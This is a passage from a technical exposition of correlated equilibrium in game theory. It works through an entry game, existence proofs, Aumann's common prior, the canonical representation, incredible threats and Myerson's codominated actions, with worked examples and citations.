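The entry game with *w* = 10 is small enough to describe the whole polytope. Player 1 never obeys a recommendation to stay out, since In-then-Y always pays at least 11. That leaves four probabilities, *a* for (X, X), *b* for (X, Y), *c* for (Y, X) and *d* for (Y, Y). After In-then-X, switching to Y gains 9 if player 2 heard X and loses 3 if player 2 heard Y, so 9*a* − 3*b* ≤ 0, or 3*a* ≤ *b*. After In-then-Y, the gains and losses are reversed, which gives *d* ≤ 3*c*. Player 2's constraints are 3*a* ≤ *c* and *d*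 ≤ 3*b*. Out never tempts player 1, so these four inequalities are the only incentive constraints that matter. The polytope has five corners:

| (X, X) | (X, Y) | (Y, X) | (Y, Y) | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17 and 11 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 and 17 |
| 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 | 13.25 each |
| 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 14 each |
| 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 0 | about 12.29 each |

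The first three rows are the game's Nash equilibria. The fourth is the mediator's distribution with *p* = 1/5. In the last row, the mediator sometimes tells both players to choose X. Obeying is still best for each player in expectation, but both are worse off than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

Raising *w* to 13 adds the constraint 2*c* ≤ *d* for distributions in which player 1 always enters. This constraint excludes the second and last corners, where player 1 would leave after hearing In-then-Y.

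The Nash equilibria do not form a convex set, because the coin toss lies halfway between the first two rows and no pair of independent mixed strategies can produce it. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) contrast, in general terms, the convex polytope of correlated equilibria with the mathematically complex set of Nash equilibria.

Finding the NFCE with the highest total payoff is a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. In extensive-form games, this program can be exponentially larger than the game tree. Because the constraints are linear, rational payoffs in the table give rational probabilities at every corner of the set of NFCEs, as Jiang and Leyton-Brown note in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. Nash equilibria can have irrational probabilities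 even when the payoffs are rational, as in the only equilibrium of the three-man poker game that Nash solved.

Every Nash equilibrium belongs to the polytope, since it is the simplest case of a lottery over Nash equilibria. When each player *j* draws a plan independently from a mixed strategy $\alpha_j$, a recommendation reveals nothing about the other players' plans, and the constraint becomes

$$R_i(s_i,s_i')=\alpha_i(s_i)\,\bigl[U_i(s_i',\alpha_{-i})-U_i(s_i,\alpha_{-i})\bigr]\le 0.$$

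Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the incentive constraint because any plan it plays with positive probability is a best reply, so the expected gain from switching to another plan is zero or negative. Conversely, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008) point out in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* that an NFCE in which the players' plans are independent is a Nash equilibrium.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

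Since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, every finite extensive-form game has an NFCE. But Nash's theorem relies on a fixed-point theorem, a much more powerful tool than one would expect to need to show that some linear inequalities have a solution. According to Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, this puzzle motivated Hart and Schmeidler (1989), who gave an elementary proof in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria* using only linear duality. Nau and McCardle (1990) independently gave another elementary proof in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*.

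Von Stengel, in *Correlated Equilibria*, presents Hart and Schmeidler's argument as an auxiliary zero-sum game between the mediator and an adversary. The mediator picks a joint plan. The adversary picks a player *i* and two of that player's plans, *a* and *b*, proposing that player *i* switch to *b* when told *a*. If the joint plan assigns *a* to player *i*, the adversary wins player *i*'s gain from the switch, which may be negative. Otherwise both payoffs are zero.

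If the mediator draws the joint plan from $\mu$, the adversary's expected winnings from this proposal are $R_i(a,b)$. An NFCE is therefore a distribution under which no proposal gives the adversary positive expected winnings. The question is whether such a distribution always exists.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of a finite zero-sum game is the same whichever side reveals its mixed strategy first. So if the mediator can respond to each mixture of proposals with a distribution that holds the adversary's expected payoff to zero, then some single distribution holds that payoff to zero or less against every proposal. The minimax theorem follows from linear programming duality, so this step needs no fixed-point theorem.

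Let $y^i_{ab}$ be the probability with which the adversary proposes that player *i* switch from *a* to *b*. For each player, the mediator treats these numbers as a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random from one plan to another. From plan *a*, the process jumps to *b* with probability $y^i_{ab}$ and otherwise stays where it is. Every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution, which the jumps leave unchanged, and one can find it by solving linear equations. In a stationary distribution $x_i$, the probability flowing out of each plan equals the probability flowing in:

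$$x_i(a)\sum_b y^i_{ab}=\sum_c x_i(c)\,y^i_{ca}.$$

The mediator draws each player's plan from that player's stationary distribution, independently of the others. Applying the adversary's proposals can change player *i*'s plan in a given draw, but not the probability of each plan. Since the other players' plans are independent of player *i*'s, the expected payoff does not change either, and the adversary's expected winnings are zero.

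In the entry game, suppose the adversary proposes three switches to player 1, each with the probability shown:

- from In-then-Y to Out, with probability 1/2
- from Out to In-then-X, with probability 1/4
- from In-then-X to In-then-Y, with probability 1/4

The mediator replies by drawing In-then-Y with probability 1/5 and each of the other two plans with probability 2/5. Each switch then happens with probability 1/10. The switches form a closed loop, so whatever player 1 gains on one part of it is lost on the rest, regardless of *w* and of what player 2 does. As Papadimitriou and Roughgarden observe, the mediator can work out the reply without knowing any payoffs.

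The argument is even shorter for coarse correlated equilibria. In *Computation of exact equilibria* (Farina, 2024), the adversary names a player and a replacement plan that does not depend on any recommendation. The mediator draws each player's plan with the same relative probabilities that the adversary uses for that player's replacements. The recommended plan and the replacement then have the same distribution, so the adversary again wins nothing on average.

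Hart and Schmeidler also extended their result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium. For finite games, their argument proves that a suitable distribution exists but does not directly produce it. The mediator's reply depends on the adversary's mixture, and a reply that defeats one mixture may lose to another. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden turned the proof into an algorithm that combines many such replies, but it is efficient only when players do not have too many plans.

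## Why recommendations can stand for any outside signals

The incentive constraints cover only one kind of message, a recommended plan. People also take cues from the weather, the news and one another's habits, and these signals are rarely recommendations. A mediator who recommends plans can still arrange every outcome that such signals can support, as long as every signal arrives before play starts and carries no information about the game's own chance moves.

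### A general model of signals

Aumann describes outside signals with a set Ω of states of the world, exactly one of which is true. Each player has an information partition, which divides the states into cells. The player learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within a cell apart, just as a player in a game tree cannot tell apart the nodes of an information set. All the players assign the same probabilities to the states, given by a common prior π. Each player *i* also has a rule $\sigma_i$ that assigns a plan to every state. The rule must assign the same plan to all states in a cell, because player *i* cannot tell them apart.

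The rules form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by switching after any signal. For a finite Ω, this means that for every player *i*, every cell *C* of their partition and every alternative plan $s_i'$,

$$\sum_{\omega\in C}\pi(\omega)\,\bigl[U_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i}(\omega))-U_i(\sigma(\omega))\bigr]\le 0.$$

Dividing the left side by the probability of *C* gives player *i*'s expected gain from switching, given what they have learned.

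In the entry game with *w* = 12.5, player 1 can see the weather but not the railway station, and player 2 knows only whether the morning train was late. The table sorts the eight equally likely states by what each player sees.

| Player 1 sees | Player 1's plan | Train late: player 2 plays X | Train on time: player 2 plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | In-then-X | 0 states | 3 states |
| Cloud | In-then-Y | 1 state | 2 states |
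| Rain | In-then-Y | 1 state | 1 state |

If the train is late, the sun is not out, so player 1 plays Y. Player 2 then gets 17 from X and 14 from Y. If the train is on time, player 1 is equally likely to play X or Y, and player 2 gets, on average, 9.5 from X and 12.5 from Y. Player 2's rule is therefore optimal. Player 1's expected payoffs are as follows, with the best in bold.

| Player 1 knows | Chance that player 2 plays X | In-then-X | In-then-Y | Out |
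|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | **17** | 14 | 12.5 |
| Cloud | 1/3 | 12 | **13** | 12.5 |
| Rain | 1/2 | 9.5 | **12.5** | **12.5** |
| Only that the weather calls for In-then-Y | 2/5 | 11 | **12.8** | 12.5 |

The first three rows show that player 1's rule is also optimal, although Out would do just as well in the rain. In the last row, player 1 cannot see the weather and has only a mediator's recommendation.

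### Replacing the signals with plans

Such a mediator draws one of the eight states, looks up the plan each player would have chosen in it, and tells each player their own plan but not the state. Player 2 learns exactly as much as before. Player 1 learns less, because "In, then Y" could mean either cloud or rain. Obeying the recommendation is still best. The general proof takes three steps.

1. Let $\mu(\tau)$ be the total prior probability of the states in which the players' rules produce the joint plan $\tau$. This is the mediator's distribution.
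2. Fix a player *i*, a plan $s_i$ and an alternative $s_i'$. The inequality above holds in every cell where player *i* chooses $s_i$. Adding these inequalities gives one that covers all the states in which player *i* chooses $s_i$.
3. The expression in square brackets depends on the state only through the joint plan. Grouping the states by joint plan therefore gives

$$\sum_{\tau:\,\tau_i=s_i}\mu(\tau)\,\bigl[U_i(s_i',\tau_{-i})-U_i(\tau)\bigr]\le 0,$$

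which is the incentive constraint $R_i(s_i,s_i')\le 0$.

If the alternative is no better than $s_i$ after any of the signals that lead to $s_i$, it cannot be better on average over those signals. In the example, three of the five states that lead to In-then-Y are cloudy and two are rainy, so obeying is worth 13 × 3/5 + 12.5 × 2/5 = 12.8. The same averaging gives 11 for In-then-X, and Out stays at 12.5.

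The converse needs no calculation, since a mediator's recommendations are signals in the model. The states are the joint plans, and each of player *i*'s cells contains all the joint plans that give player *i* the same plan. Outside signals of every kind and private recommendations therefore produce the same set of distributions over joint plans. This result is called the canonical representation, a name that Forges and Ray trace to a 1985 article by Forges. Moulin and Vial had already described the result in 1978 as known and easy to check, and Aumann says a conversation with Lloyd Shapley made the equivalence clear to him.

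With the canonical representation, we can find out what players could achieve in the entry game by considering just six probabilities, one for each combination of reduced plans. Otherwise, we would have to search through sets of states of every size, with every possible partition.

The result is a special case of the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson stated in a general form in 1982. In his version, players can have private information and communicate in any way they like. Whatever they achieve in equilibrium, they can also achieve by reporting their information honestly to a mediator and then obeying its recommendations. In a normal-form game the players have nothing to report, so only the part about obeying recommendations applies.

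Removing information that a player was not using leaves obedience optimal, but adding information can make it suboptimal, so the argument works in only one direction. If player 1 could also see the station, they would learn from a late train that player 2 was about to play X. In-then-Y would then give player 1 a payoff of 11, so they would choose Out and get 12.5. The equivalence also concerns all possible signals taken together. Two players who observe only this weather and this train cannot reproduce every correlated equilibrium of the entry game.

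### Trees and mixed recommendations

The proof treats a plan as a single choice, so it applies to the normal form of any finite extensive-form game. A player who sees their signal and then decides move by move still ends up following some plan, since no further outside information reaches them. Signals that arrive during play can support other outcomes.

The condition about chance moves also matters in a tree. In Kuhn poker, $U_i$ is an average over six equally likely deals. If player 1 saw player 2's card before the first move, player 1 would no longer consider the deals equally likely, and the inequality for each cell would use the wrong payoffs.

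A mediator might also recommend mixed strategies, such as telling a player to choose X a quarter of the time. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, prove that this gains nothing in a class of two-player games that includes extensive-form ones. In their proof, the mediator draws a pair of mixed strategies, then independently draws one plan from each and recommends those plans instead.

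If a player would have obeyed the mixed strategy *x*, every plan that *x* uses must be a best reply to what the player expects after hearing *x*. Otherwise, the player could gain by replacing that plan. A player who hears only the plan will therefore obey it too, for the same reason as in a lottery over Nash equilibria, and the players' expected payoffs do not change.

In the entry game with *w* = 10, a mediator could tell player 1 to enter and each player to choose X with probability 1/4. Recommending (X, X), (X, Y), (Y, X) and (Y, Y) with probabilities 1/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 9/16 has the same effect. In larger trees, several mixtures of plans can produce the same behaviour, and the mediator can use any of them.

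### Equilibrium without a mediator

Aumann's 1987 article uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. It starts from an apparent circularity in the justification for Nash equilibrium, where player 1 has a reason to play their part only if they expect player 2 to do the same, and vice versa. Aumann wanted to derive equilibrium from how rational individuals handle uncertainty.

In this version, a state of the world specifies everything a player might be unsure about, including what each player will do. Players know their own choice but generally not the others'. A player is Bayes rational in a state if their choice maximises their expected payoff given their information. Aumann proved that if the players share a common prior and are all Bayes rational in every state, the distribution of their joint choices is a correlated equilibrium.

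Rationality in every cell is the same inequality as before, so the same proof works, and Aumann calls it "embarrassingly easy". But the theorem holds without anyone building a device, sending a message or agreeing to coordinate. It assumes that rationality is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows that all the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is equivalent to assuming that the players are rational in every state, because whatever holds in every state is common knowledge, and if rationality is common knowledge, one can discard the states that the players commonly know to be false.

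*Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) gives the theorem that a distribution is a correlated equilibrium if and only if it is the common prior over joint choices in some model where rationality is common knowledge.

Nobody in the theorem has to randomise. Each player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities express what the others don't know about it. Aumann illustrates this with a game in which player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses one of three tables:

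- In the first table, Top-Left gives player 3 a payoff of 3, and Bottom-Left gives player 1 a payoff of 1.
- In the second, Top-Left and Bottom-Right each give everyone 2.
- In the third, Bottom-Right gives player 3 a payoff of 3, and Bottom-Left gives player 2 a payoff of 1.

All other payoffs are zero. No Nash equilibrium gives any player more than 1. But suppose that player 3 considers Top-Left and Bottom-Right equally likely and rules out the other two combinations. The second table then gives player 3 a payoff of 2, while the other two tables each give player 3 only 1.5 on average, so player 3 picks the second table and everyone gets 2. Players 1 and 2 can act alike without colluding. For example, they might have gone to the same business school, and player 3 might expect them to act alike without knowing what the school teaches. If player 3 did know, they would choose the table that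 gives them 3, and players 1 and 2 would get zero.

### The dispute over the common prior

Aumann concluded that equilibrium was "an unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view of the world, in which people assign probabilities to everything they are unsure of. But he acknowledged that the common prior in his model does not follow from that view.

Under a common prior, players may disagree after receiving their signals, but only because their information differs. Aumann gives several reasons for accepting this assumption. Economists already make it almost everywhere, including in the chance moves of game trees, whose probabilities are the same for every player. Probabilities also differ from tastes, since it makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is but not what one ought to enjoy, and people criticise wishful thinking as a mistake. Finally, the assumption lets economists isolate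 the effects of information.

*A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) collects some of the objections to the common prior. Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability Aumann built on, allowed that two reasonable people with the same evidence might have different degrees of confidence in a proposition. Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that it makes little sense to give individuals their own beliefs and then require those beliefs to be equal. Aumann thought Savage might have accepted the common prior as an additional standard of reasonableness. This standard could be an axiom that risk-averse people with the same information never bet against each other when their rationality is common knowledge. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, considers Aumann's defence purely formal and looks for a better basis in symmetric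 reasoning, the idea that people who reason alike will draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, asks what the prior represents. The set of states might be just a way to describe what the players now believe about the game, about each other's beliefs, and so on. In that case, the players never held a prior at an earlier stage, and neither the common prior nor the distribution in Aumann's conclusion has a clear meaning. Alternatively, the players might have assigned probabilities to every state at a real earlier stage. Gul considers this interpretation distinctly non-Bayesian. It also requires the players to have had beliefs about their own future actions, which he finds as problematic as the common prior.

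Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, respond to the first half of this dilemma by characterising local versions of the common prior for situations with no earlier stage, where we have only the players' present beliefs about one another. However, Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows that these beliefs may not reveal much. He takes any finite model in which the players have different priors but agree about which states are possible and, for any number *N*, finds another finite model with a common prior and the same beliefs about beliefs up to level *N*. So no finite list of questions about what such players think, what they think the others think, and so on could show that they lack a common prior.

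Aumann discussed beliefs about one's own actions in 1987. He argued that the states of the world describe the game as seen by an outside observer, who does not know what the players will choose. Player 1 needs this outside view because player 2 is reasoning about what player 1 might do. The view does not limit player 1's freedom, and player 1 does not treat their own choice as evidence. In the entry game, player 1 infers from the sunshine that the train is on time, and so chooses In-then-X. Choosing In-then-X in the rain would not make the train more likely to be on time.

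This answers the worry about free choice better than it answers Gul's worry about the common prior. An observer may assign probabilities to what the players will do, but the theorem needs the players to share those probabilities. If a mediator announces the distribution, the players have a reason to share it, but without a mediator the common prior is an assumption about what they believe.

### What remains without a common prior

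Without the common prior, each player *i* has a separate prior $\pi_i$, and the result is a subjective correlated equilibrium. The canonical representation still holds, because its proof adds up one player's inequalities at a time, but each player has their own distribution over joint plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* splits Aumann's theorem into the same two parts, with rationality in every state giving a correlated equilibrium and the common prior making it objective.

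Aumann uses a two-player zero-sum game to show how little the subjective version rules out. The table gives player 1's payoffs, and player 2's are their negatives.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only correlated equilibrium is Top-Left, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of −1. Now suppose that player 1 always picks Middle or Bottom and player 2 always picks Centre or Right. Whichever of these they pick, each player believes there is a 2/3 chance that the combination will be one of the two that pay them 9. Each therefore expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, even though their payoffs always add up to zero. Neither switches, because player 1 would expect only 2 from Top and player 2 would expect only 2 from Left.

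Aumann reports that any two-player game without weakly dominated moves has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which both players expect nearly their highest possible payoffs. He objects that such beliefs hide the conflict of interest that game theory is meant to analyse.

Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, show that common knowledge of rationality without a common prior implies exactly what they call correlated rationalizability. Each player's plan must be a best reply to some belief about the others' plans, and that belief can include only plans that pass the same test. They prove this equivalent to a posteriori equilibrium, which Aumann proposed in 1974. This is a stricter kind of subjective correlated equilibrium in which players must play a best reply even after signals they considered impossible. Forges and Ray note that this extra requirement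 makes no difference when the players share a prior.

In the entry game with *w* = 12.5, common knowledge of rationality alone rules out nothing. Player 1 can enter and play X, certain that player 2 will play Y, while player 2 plays X, certain that player 1 will play Y. Each expects 17 but gets 2. With a common prior, (X, X) can occur with probability at most 1/10, because the incentive constraints require (X, Y), (Y, X) and (Y, Y) each to be at least three times as likely as (X, X).

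### What players believe after their signals

The canonical representation preserves how often each joint plan occurs, and therefore everyone's expected payoff before the signals arrive, but not what players believe afterwards. Bach and Perea (2020), in *Two definitions of correlated equilibrium*, show that the original and canonical versions can differ in both beliefs and behaviour once the signals have arrived. Common belief in rationality and a common prior characterise the original version. The canonical version also needs what they call the one-theory-per-choice condition, that a player who makes a given choice always has the same belief about the others.

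The weather does not satisfy this condition. Player 1 chooses In-then-Y in both cloud and rain, but player 2 plays X with probability 1/3 in cloud and 1/2 in rain. A player 1 who hears only the mediator's recommendation of In-then-Y assigns X a probability of 2/5. This difference can affect behaviour because Out is as good as In-then-Y in the rain. An extra cent for choosing Out would therefore persuade player 1 in the rain, but not after the mediator recommends In-then-Y, when Out's expected payoff is 0.3 lower.

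Aumann knew that players can play the same way while holding different beliefs. In one of his examples, three players each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and everyone's payoff depends on whether the sum is odd or even. If player 2 watches player 1's coin, and everyone knows this, player 2 can tell what player 1 will do, but player 3's coin still makes odd and even equally likely. Player 2 has no reason to act differently, so Aumann treats the two situations as equivalent for practical purposes. This is reasonable for predicting how often each outcome will occur, but an experimenter who asks subjects about their beliefs, or changes the payoffs after they have seen their signals, needs to know what the signals were.

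### Literal and figurative mediators

The mediator is literal when someone draws a joint plan and tells the players their parts, as an experimenter does in a laboratory. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give the everyday example of a traffic light. In such cases, the common prior is a shared belief about a known device. Kline, Huang and Man (2025), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, also take the mediator literally and model mistakes by slightly perturbing the distribution of recommendations. The perturbation is the same for all players, which gives them a common basis for their beliefs about events that should never happen. In the equilibria that survive, the mediator never recommends a weakly dominated plan, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

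When players respond to real signals, such as the weather or a train, nobody actually makes recommendations. The mediator is a compact way to describe how the signals affect play. In Aumann's 1987 theorem, there may be no identifiable signal, and the mediator's distribution summarises what the players believe about one another.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues discuss another figurative reading, in which a correlated equilibrium describes the long-run result of two players repeating a game and learning from experience. In normal-form games with a suitable kind of learning, the possible results are exactly those that a mediator could bring about. In their wider class of games, which includes extensive-form ones, learning can produce other results when the players adjust their mixed strategies directly instead of drawing whole plans. They construct a game in which such learning can lead to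 a pair of average payoffs that no NFCE provides. Each player could explain the results by imagining a mediator whom that player would have been right to obey, but no single mediator would satisfy both. This discrepancy does not arise in some simpler games, such as those in which one player receives private information and then each player makes a single choice without seeing the other's.

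## Unreached moves, and obedience once play has begun

The incentive constraint compares plans only once, after the players have heard from the mediator and before anyone has moved, but a player can stop obeying at any information set. Under perfect recall, players who have obeyed so far never gain by stopping at an information set that they thought they might reach. The definition requires nothing at other information sets, so a mediator can recommend threats that nobody would want to carry out.

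### Moves that a plan rules out

In the entry game, "Out, and X after In" is a full plan for player 1, even though player 1 can face the choice between X and Y only by disobeying the first half. Including the second half keeps the definition simple, because a full plan is then one free choice per information set. It also specifies what player 1 should do after entering by mistake.

The extra moves in a full plan, at information sets that the player's own earlier moves rule out, do not affect which outcomes are possible in an NFCE. The proof, which follows von Stengel and Forges, compares two full plans of player *i* with the same reduced plan. If one of them permits an end point *z*, it specifies the move towards *z* at each of player *i*'s information sets on the path. Its earlier moves therefore rule out none of these sets, so the reduced plan includes the moves there, and the other full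 plan must specify the same ones. The two plans therefore permit the same end points and give everyone the same expected payoffs, whatever the other players do.

Now take an NFCE over full plans, and let the mediator cross out the ruled-out moves before passing on the recommendations. Player *i* hears a reduced plan $t_i$ whenever the mediator has drawn any full plan that reduces to it. The new incentive constraint is the sum of the old ones:

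$$\sum_{s_i\text{ reduces to }t_i}R_i(s_i,s_i')\le 0.$$

It holds because no term is positive. In the other direction, a mediator with an NFCE over reduced plans can fill each gap by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the alphabetically first move. The player then learns nothing more from the full plan than from the reduced plan, so the constraints are unchanged. Both conversions preserve the probability of every end point.

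The rule for filling gaps must not depend on what the other players hear. Suppose that Out pays 13 in the entry game, and that the mediator always recommends Out to player 1 and tosses a coin to recommend X or Y to player 2. Entering and then playing X would give player 1 an average of 9.5, and entering and then playing Y would give 12.5, so player 1 stays out. But if the mediator recommends "Out, and X after In" exactly when player 2 hears Y, player 1 can tell from the unused part of that plan that player 2 will play Y, and enters to get 17.

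### Obedience along the way

Suppose player *i* has heard $s_i$ and will reach the information set *h* with probability ρ > 0 if everyone obeys. On reaching *h*, player *i* may learn something about the chance moves and the others' plans. Could player *i* now prefer to stop following $s_i$?

Suppose that some other continuation would raise player *i*'s expected payoff at *h* by *g* > 0. Let $s_i'$ be the plan that follows $s_i$ everywhere except at *h* and at player *i*'s later information sets, where it uses the better continuation. The two plans lead to different results only if play reaches *h*, so

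$$R_i(s_i,s_i')=\mu_i(s_i)\,\rho\,g>0.$$

This violates the incentive constraint, so no better continuation exists.

In Kuhn poker, suppose the mediator recommends that player 1 check with the Queen and then fold to a bet. Given this recommendation, player 1 expects player 2 to answer a check by always betting with the King and betting half the time with the Jack. After a bet, the King is then twice as likely as the Jack. Calling has an expected payoff of 2 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = −2/3, while folding gives −1, so calling gains 1/3. Player 1 gets the Queen with probability 1/3 and then faces a bet with probability 3/4, so this situation arises a quarter of the time. Changing the fold to a call therefore raises the plan's expected payoff before the deal by 1/12, and player 1 would have rejected the recommendation at the start.

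The argument needs perfect recall because it changes moves at later information sets and assumes that play can reach them only through *h*. Suppose chance shows player 1 a red or a blue card with equal probability. Player 1 can stop and get 1, or go on, forget the colour and then have to name it. Naming red correctly pays 3, naming blue correctly pays 2, and a wrong answer pays nothing. The best plan is to go on after red, stop after blue and name red, for an average of 2. After seeing blue, however, player 1 would rather go on and name blue, which pays 2 instead of 1. Inserting this continuation makes player 1 name blue after red too, because both colours lead to the same information set, so the average falls to 1.

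### A threat that nobody would carry out

If ρ is zero, the formula gives $R_i(s_i,s_i')=0$ however large *g* is. A small game shows what this permits. Player 1 is a firm that can stay out of a market or enter it. Player 2, the firm already there, sees any entry and either fights or accommodates it. The normal form is:

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Out | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| In | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

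Suppose the mediator always recommends Out to player 1 and Fight to player 2. Player 1 gets 1 by obeying and would get 0 by entering. Player 2 gets 5 with either plan, because player 1 stays out. Neither can gain by disobeying, so this is an NFCE. But if player 1 did enter, player 2 would get 0 by fighting and 2 by accommodating, so player 2 would not want to carry out the threat that keeps player 1 out.

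*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which A threatens to destroy the world unless B hands over a dollar. B pays, A does nothing, and this is a Nash equilibrium. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) explains that such threats are a problem because the other player may see through them and deliberately move to the point where the threat would apply.

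The incentive constraints do prevent the mediator from recommending In to player 1 and Fight to player 2 in the same draw, since player 2 would then gain by accommodating. Any probability of entry is otherwise possible, provided player 2 hears Fight at least half the time when player 1 hears Out. For example, the mediator can draw (Out, Fight) and (In, Accommodate) with probability 1/2 each. Entry then happens half the time, but never when player 2 has heard Fight. The result about obedience during play does not cover player 2's choice here, because the probability ρ is conditional on the player's own recommendation.

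### Requiring equilibrium after every history

Reinhard Selten proposed subgame perfection to exclude such threats in Nash equilibrium. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines a joint plan as subgame perfect if it induces a Nash equilibrium in the part of the game that follows each node. Player 2 must then accommodate, so player 1 enters.

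With a mediator, this requirement can have little or no effect, because a subgame has to start at a node that the players can identify, and a player who has heard only their own part of a joint plan often cannot tell which plan the mediator drew. In Prokopovych and Smith (2004), *Subgame Perfect Correlated Equilibria in Repeated Games*, subgames exist because the players' past moves are public and no player's behaviour depends on earlier private messages. The mediator sends new recommendations at each stage, drawn from a distribution that depends only on the public history.

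An arrangement is a subgame-perfect correlated equilibrium if obeying is an equilibrium after every history, including those that follow disobedience. For infinitely repeated games, Prokopovych and Smith prove that one can check this a stage at a time. After each history *k*, the recommendations must form a correlated equilibrium of the one-stage game with payoffs

$$(1-\delta)\,u_i(a)+\delta\,V_i(k,a),$$

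where *a* is the combination of moves at this stage, δ is the discount factor and $V_i(k,a)$ is player *i*'s expected average payoff from then on.

A two-stage game in which the second stage counts half as much as the first illustrates the idea. At each stage, both players get 8 if both choose 1, and nothing if both choose 2. If their choices differ, the player who chose 2 gets 10 and the other gets 2. The mediator first tells both to choose 1. If both obey, the mediator then draws (1, 1), (1, 2) or (2, 1) with equal probability, which gives each player an average of 20/3, worth 10/3 after discounting. If one player disobeys, the mediator recommends the second-stage choices that give that player only 2, worth 1 after discounting. The 2 that a player gains by disobeying in the first stage is therefore less than the 7/3 lost in the second. The punishment is credible because the recommended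 choices are a Nash equilibrium of the second stage.

A mediator who reveals whole plans at the start cannot run this scheme. A player who already knows that their second-stage move will be 1 expects only 5 there, worth 2.5, so disobeying at the first stage gains 2 and loses 1.5. Subgame perfection in repeated games thus refines a different procedure, in which the mediator remains active. Prokopovych and Smith find that the resulting set of equilibrium payoffs need not be convex, so this refinement also loses a convenient property of the NFCE.

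### Codominated actions

When players cannot identify a subgame, their choices after an unexpected move depend on what they believe has happened. In a sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, each player has beliefs at each of their information sets and chooses the best strategy from there given those beliefs. The beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives for strategies that assign every move a positive probability and converge to the equilibrium strategies.

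In 1986, Myerson extended this approach to games in which players report to a mediator and receive recommended actions at each stage. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) sets out his definition of a sequential communication equilibrium. The mediator draws a mediation plan, a rule that turns the players' reports into recommendations. The definition also specifies which recommendations the mediator could ever send, even by mistake, and what the players would believe after any event, including those of probability zero. Players who have not lied to the mediator must find honesty and obedience optimal after every such recommendation.

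Myerson showed that one can find the outcomes of these equilibria by removing what he called codominated actions. These are actions that no belief can justify if everyone will avoid codominated actions later. Since the definition refers to itself, it needs some care. Let *B* be a list of actions for the players in various situations. Consider any period and any probability distribution π over mediation plans *f* and histories *y* such that the mediator recommends an action on the list with positive probability in that period and never does so afterwards. *B* is a codomination list if, in every such case, some player *i* who is told some listed action *a* has a deviation σ for which

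$$\sum_{(f,y)}\pi(f,y)\,\bigl[U_i(\sigma\mid f,y)-U_i(\text{obey}\mid f,y)\bigr]>0.$$

The sum covers the plans and histories consistent with what player *i* has seen and heard. An action is codominated if it appears on at least one codomination list.

Fight is codominated after entry because it gives player 2 a payoff of 0, while Accommodate gives 2, whatever player 2 believes about why player 1 entered. Myerson proved that an outcome is possible in a sequential communication equilibrium exactly when it is possible in an ordinary communication equilibrium whose mediator never recommends a codominated action, even after a player has disobeyed. One can therefore delete codominated actions from the tree and solve the usual linear inequalities for the remaining game. In the market game, the only outcome left is that player 1 enters and player 2 accommodates.

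Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the same test identifies the outcomes of sequential equilibria, though the mediator may need to send messages other than recommendations. In their example, player 1 chooses A, B or C and then sees a signal, *n* or *p*, with equal probability. The mediator chooses A or B. Player 2 learns whether the two choices differ and decides whether to punish player 1. Player 1 gains 1 if the choices differ, loses 1 if punished and loses 3 by choosing C. Player 2 loses 1 by punishing unless player 1 chose C and saw *p*.

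The mediator wants to recommend A or B at random, match player 1's choice and have player 2 punish any mismatch. Player 2 will punish only if certain that player 1 chose C and saw *p*. With recommendations alone, player 2 would give this a probability of at most 1/2, because a player 1 who had chosen C by mistake would send whatever report made punishment least likely.

A "free pass" solves the problem. The mediator might, by a rare mistake, promise player 1 that there will be no punishment. Player 1 would then have no reason to lie after slipping to C, but the mediator might, by another rare mistake, recommend punishment anyway. Let the two mistakes and player 1's slip each have probability 1/*k*, and let player 1 disobey an ordinary recommendation with probability of order 1/*k*<sup>4</sup>. All three errors occur together with probability of order 1/*k*<sup>3</sup>, so when *k* is large,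 player 2 is almost sure that they explain the mismatch. This belief passes the formal test, but player 2 is then attributing a simple act of disobedience to a chain of three mistakes.

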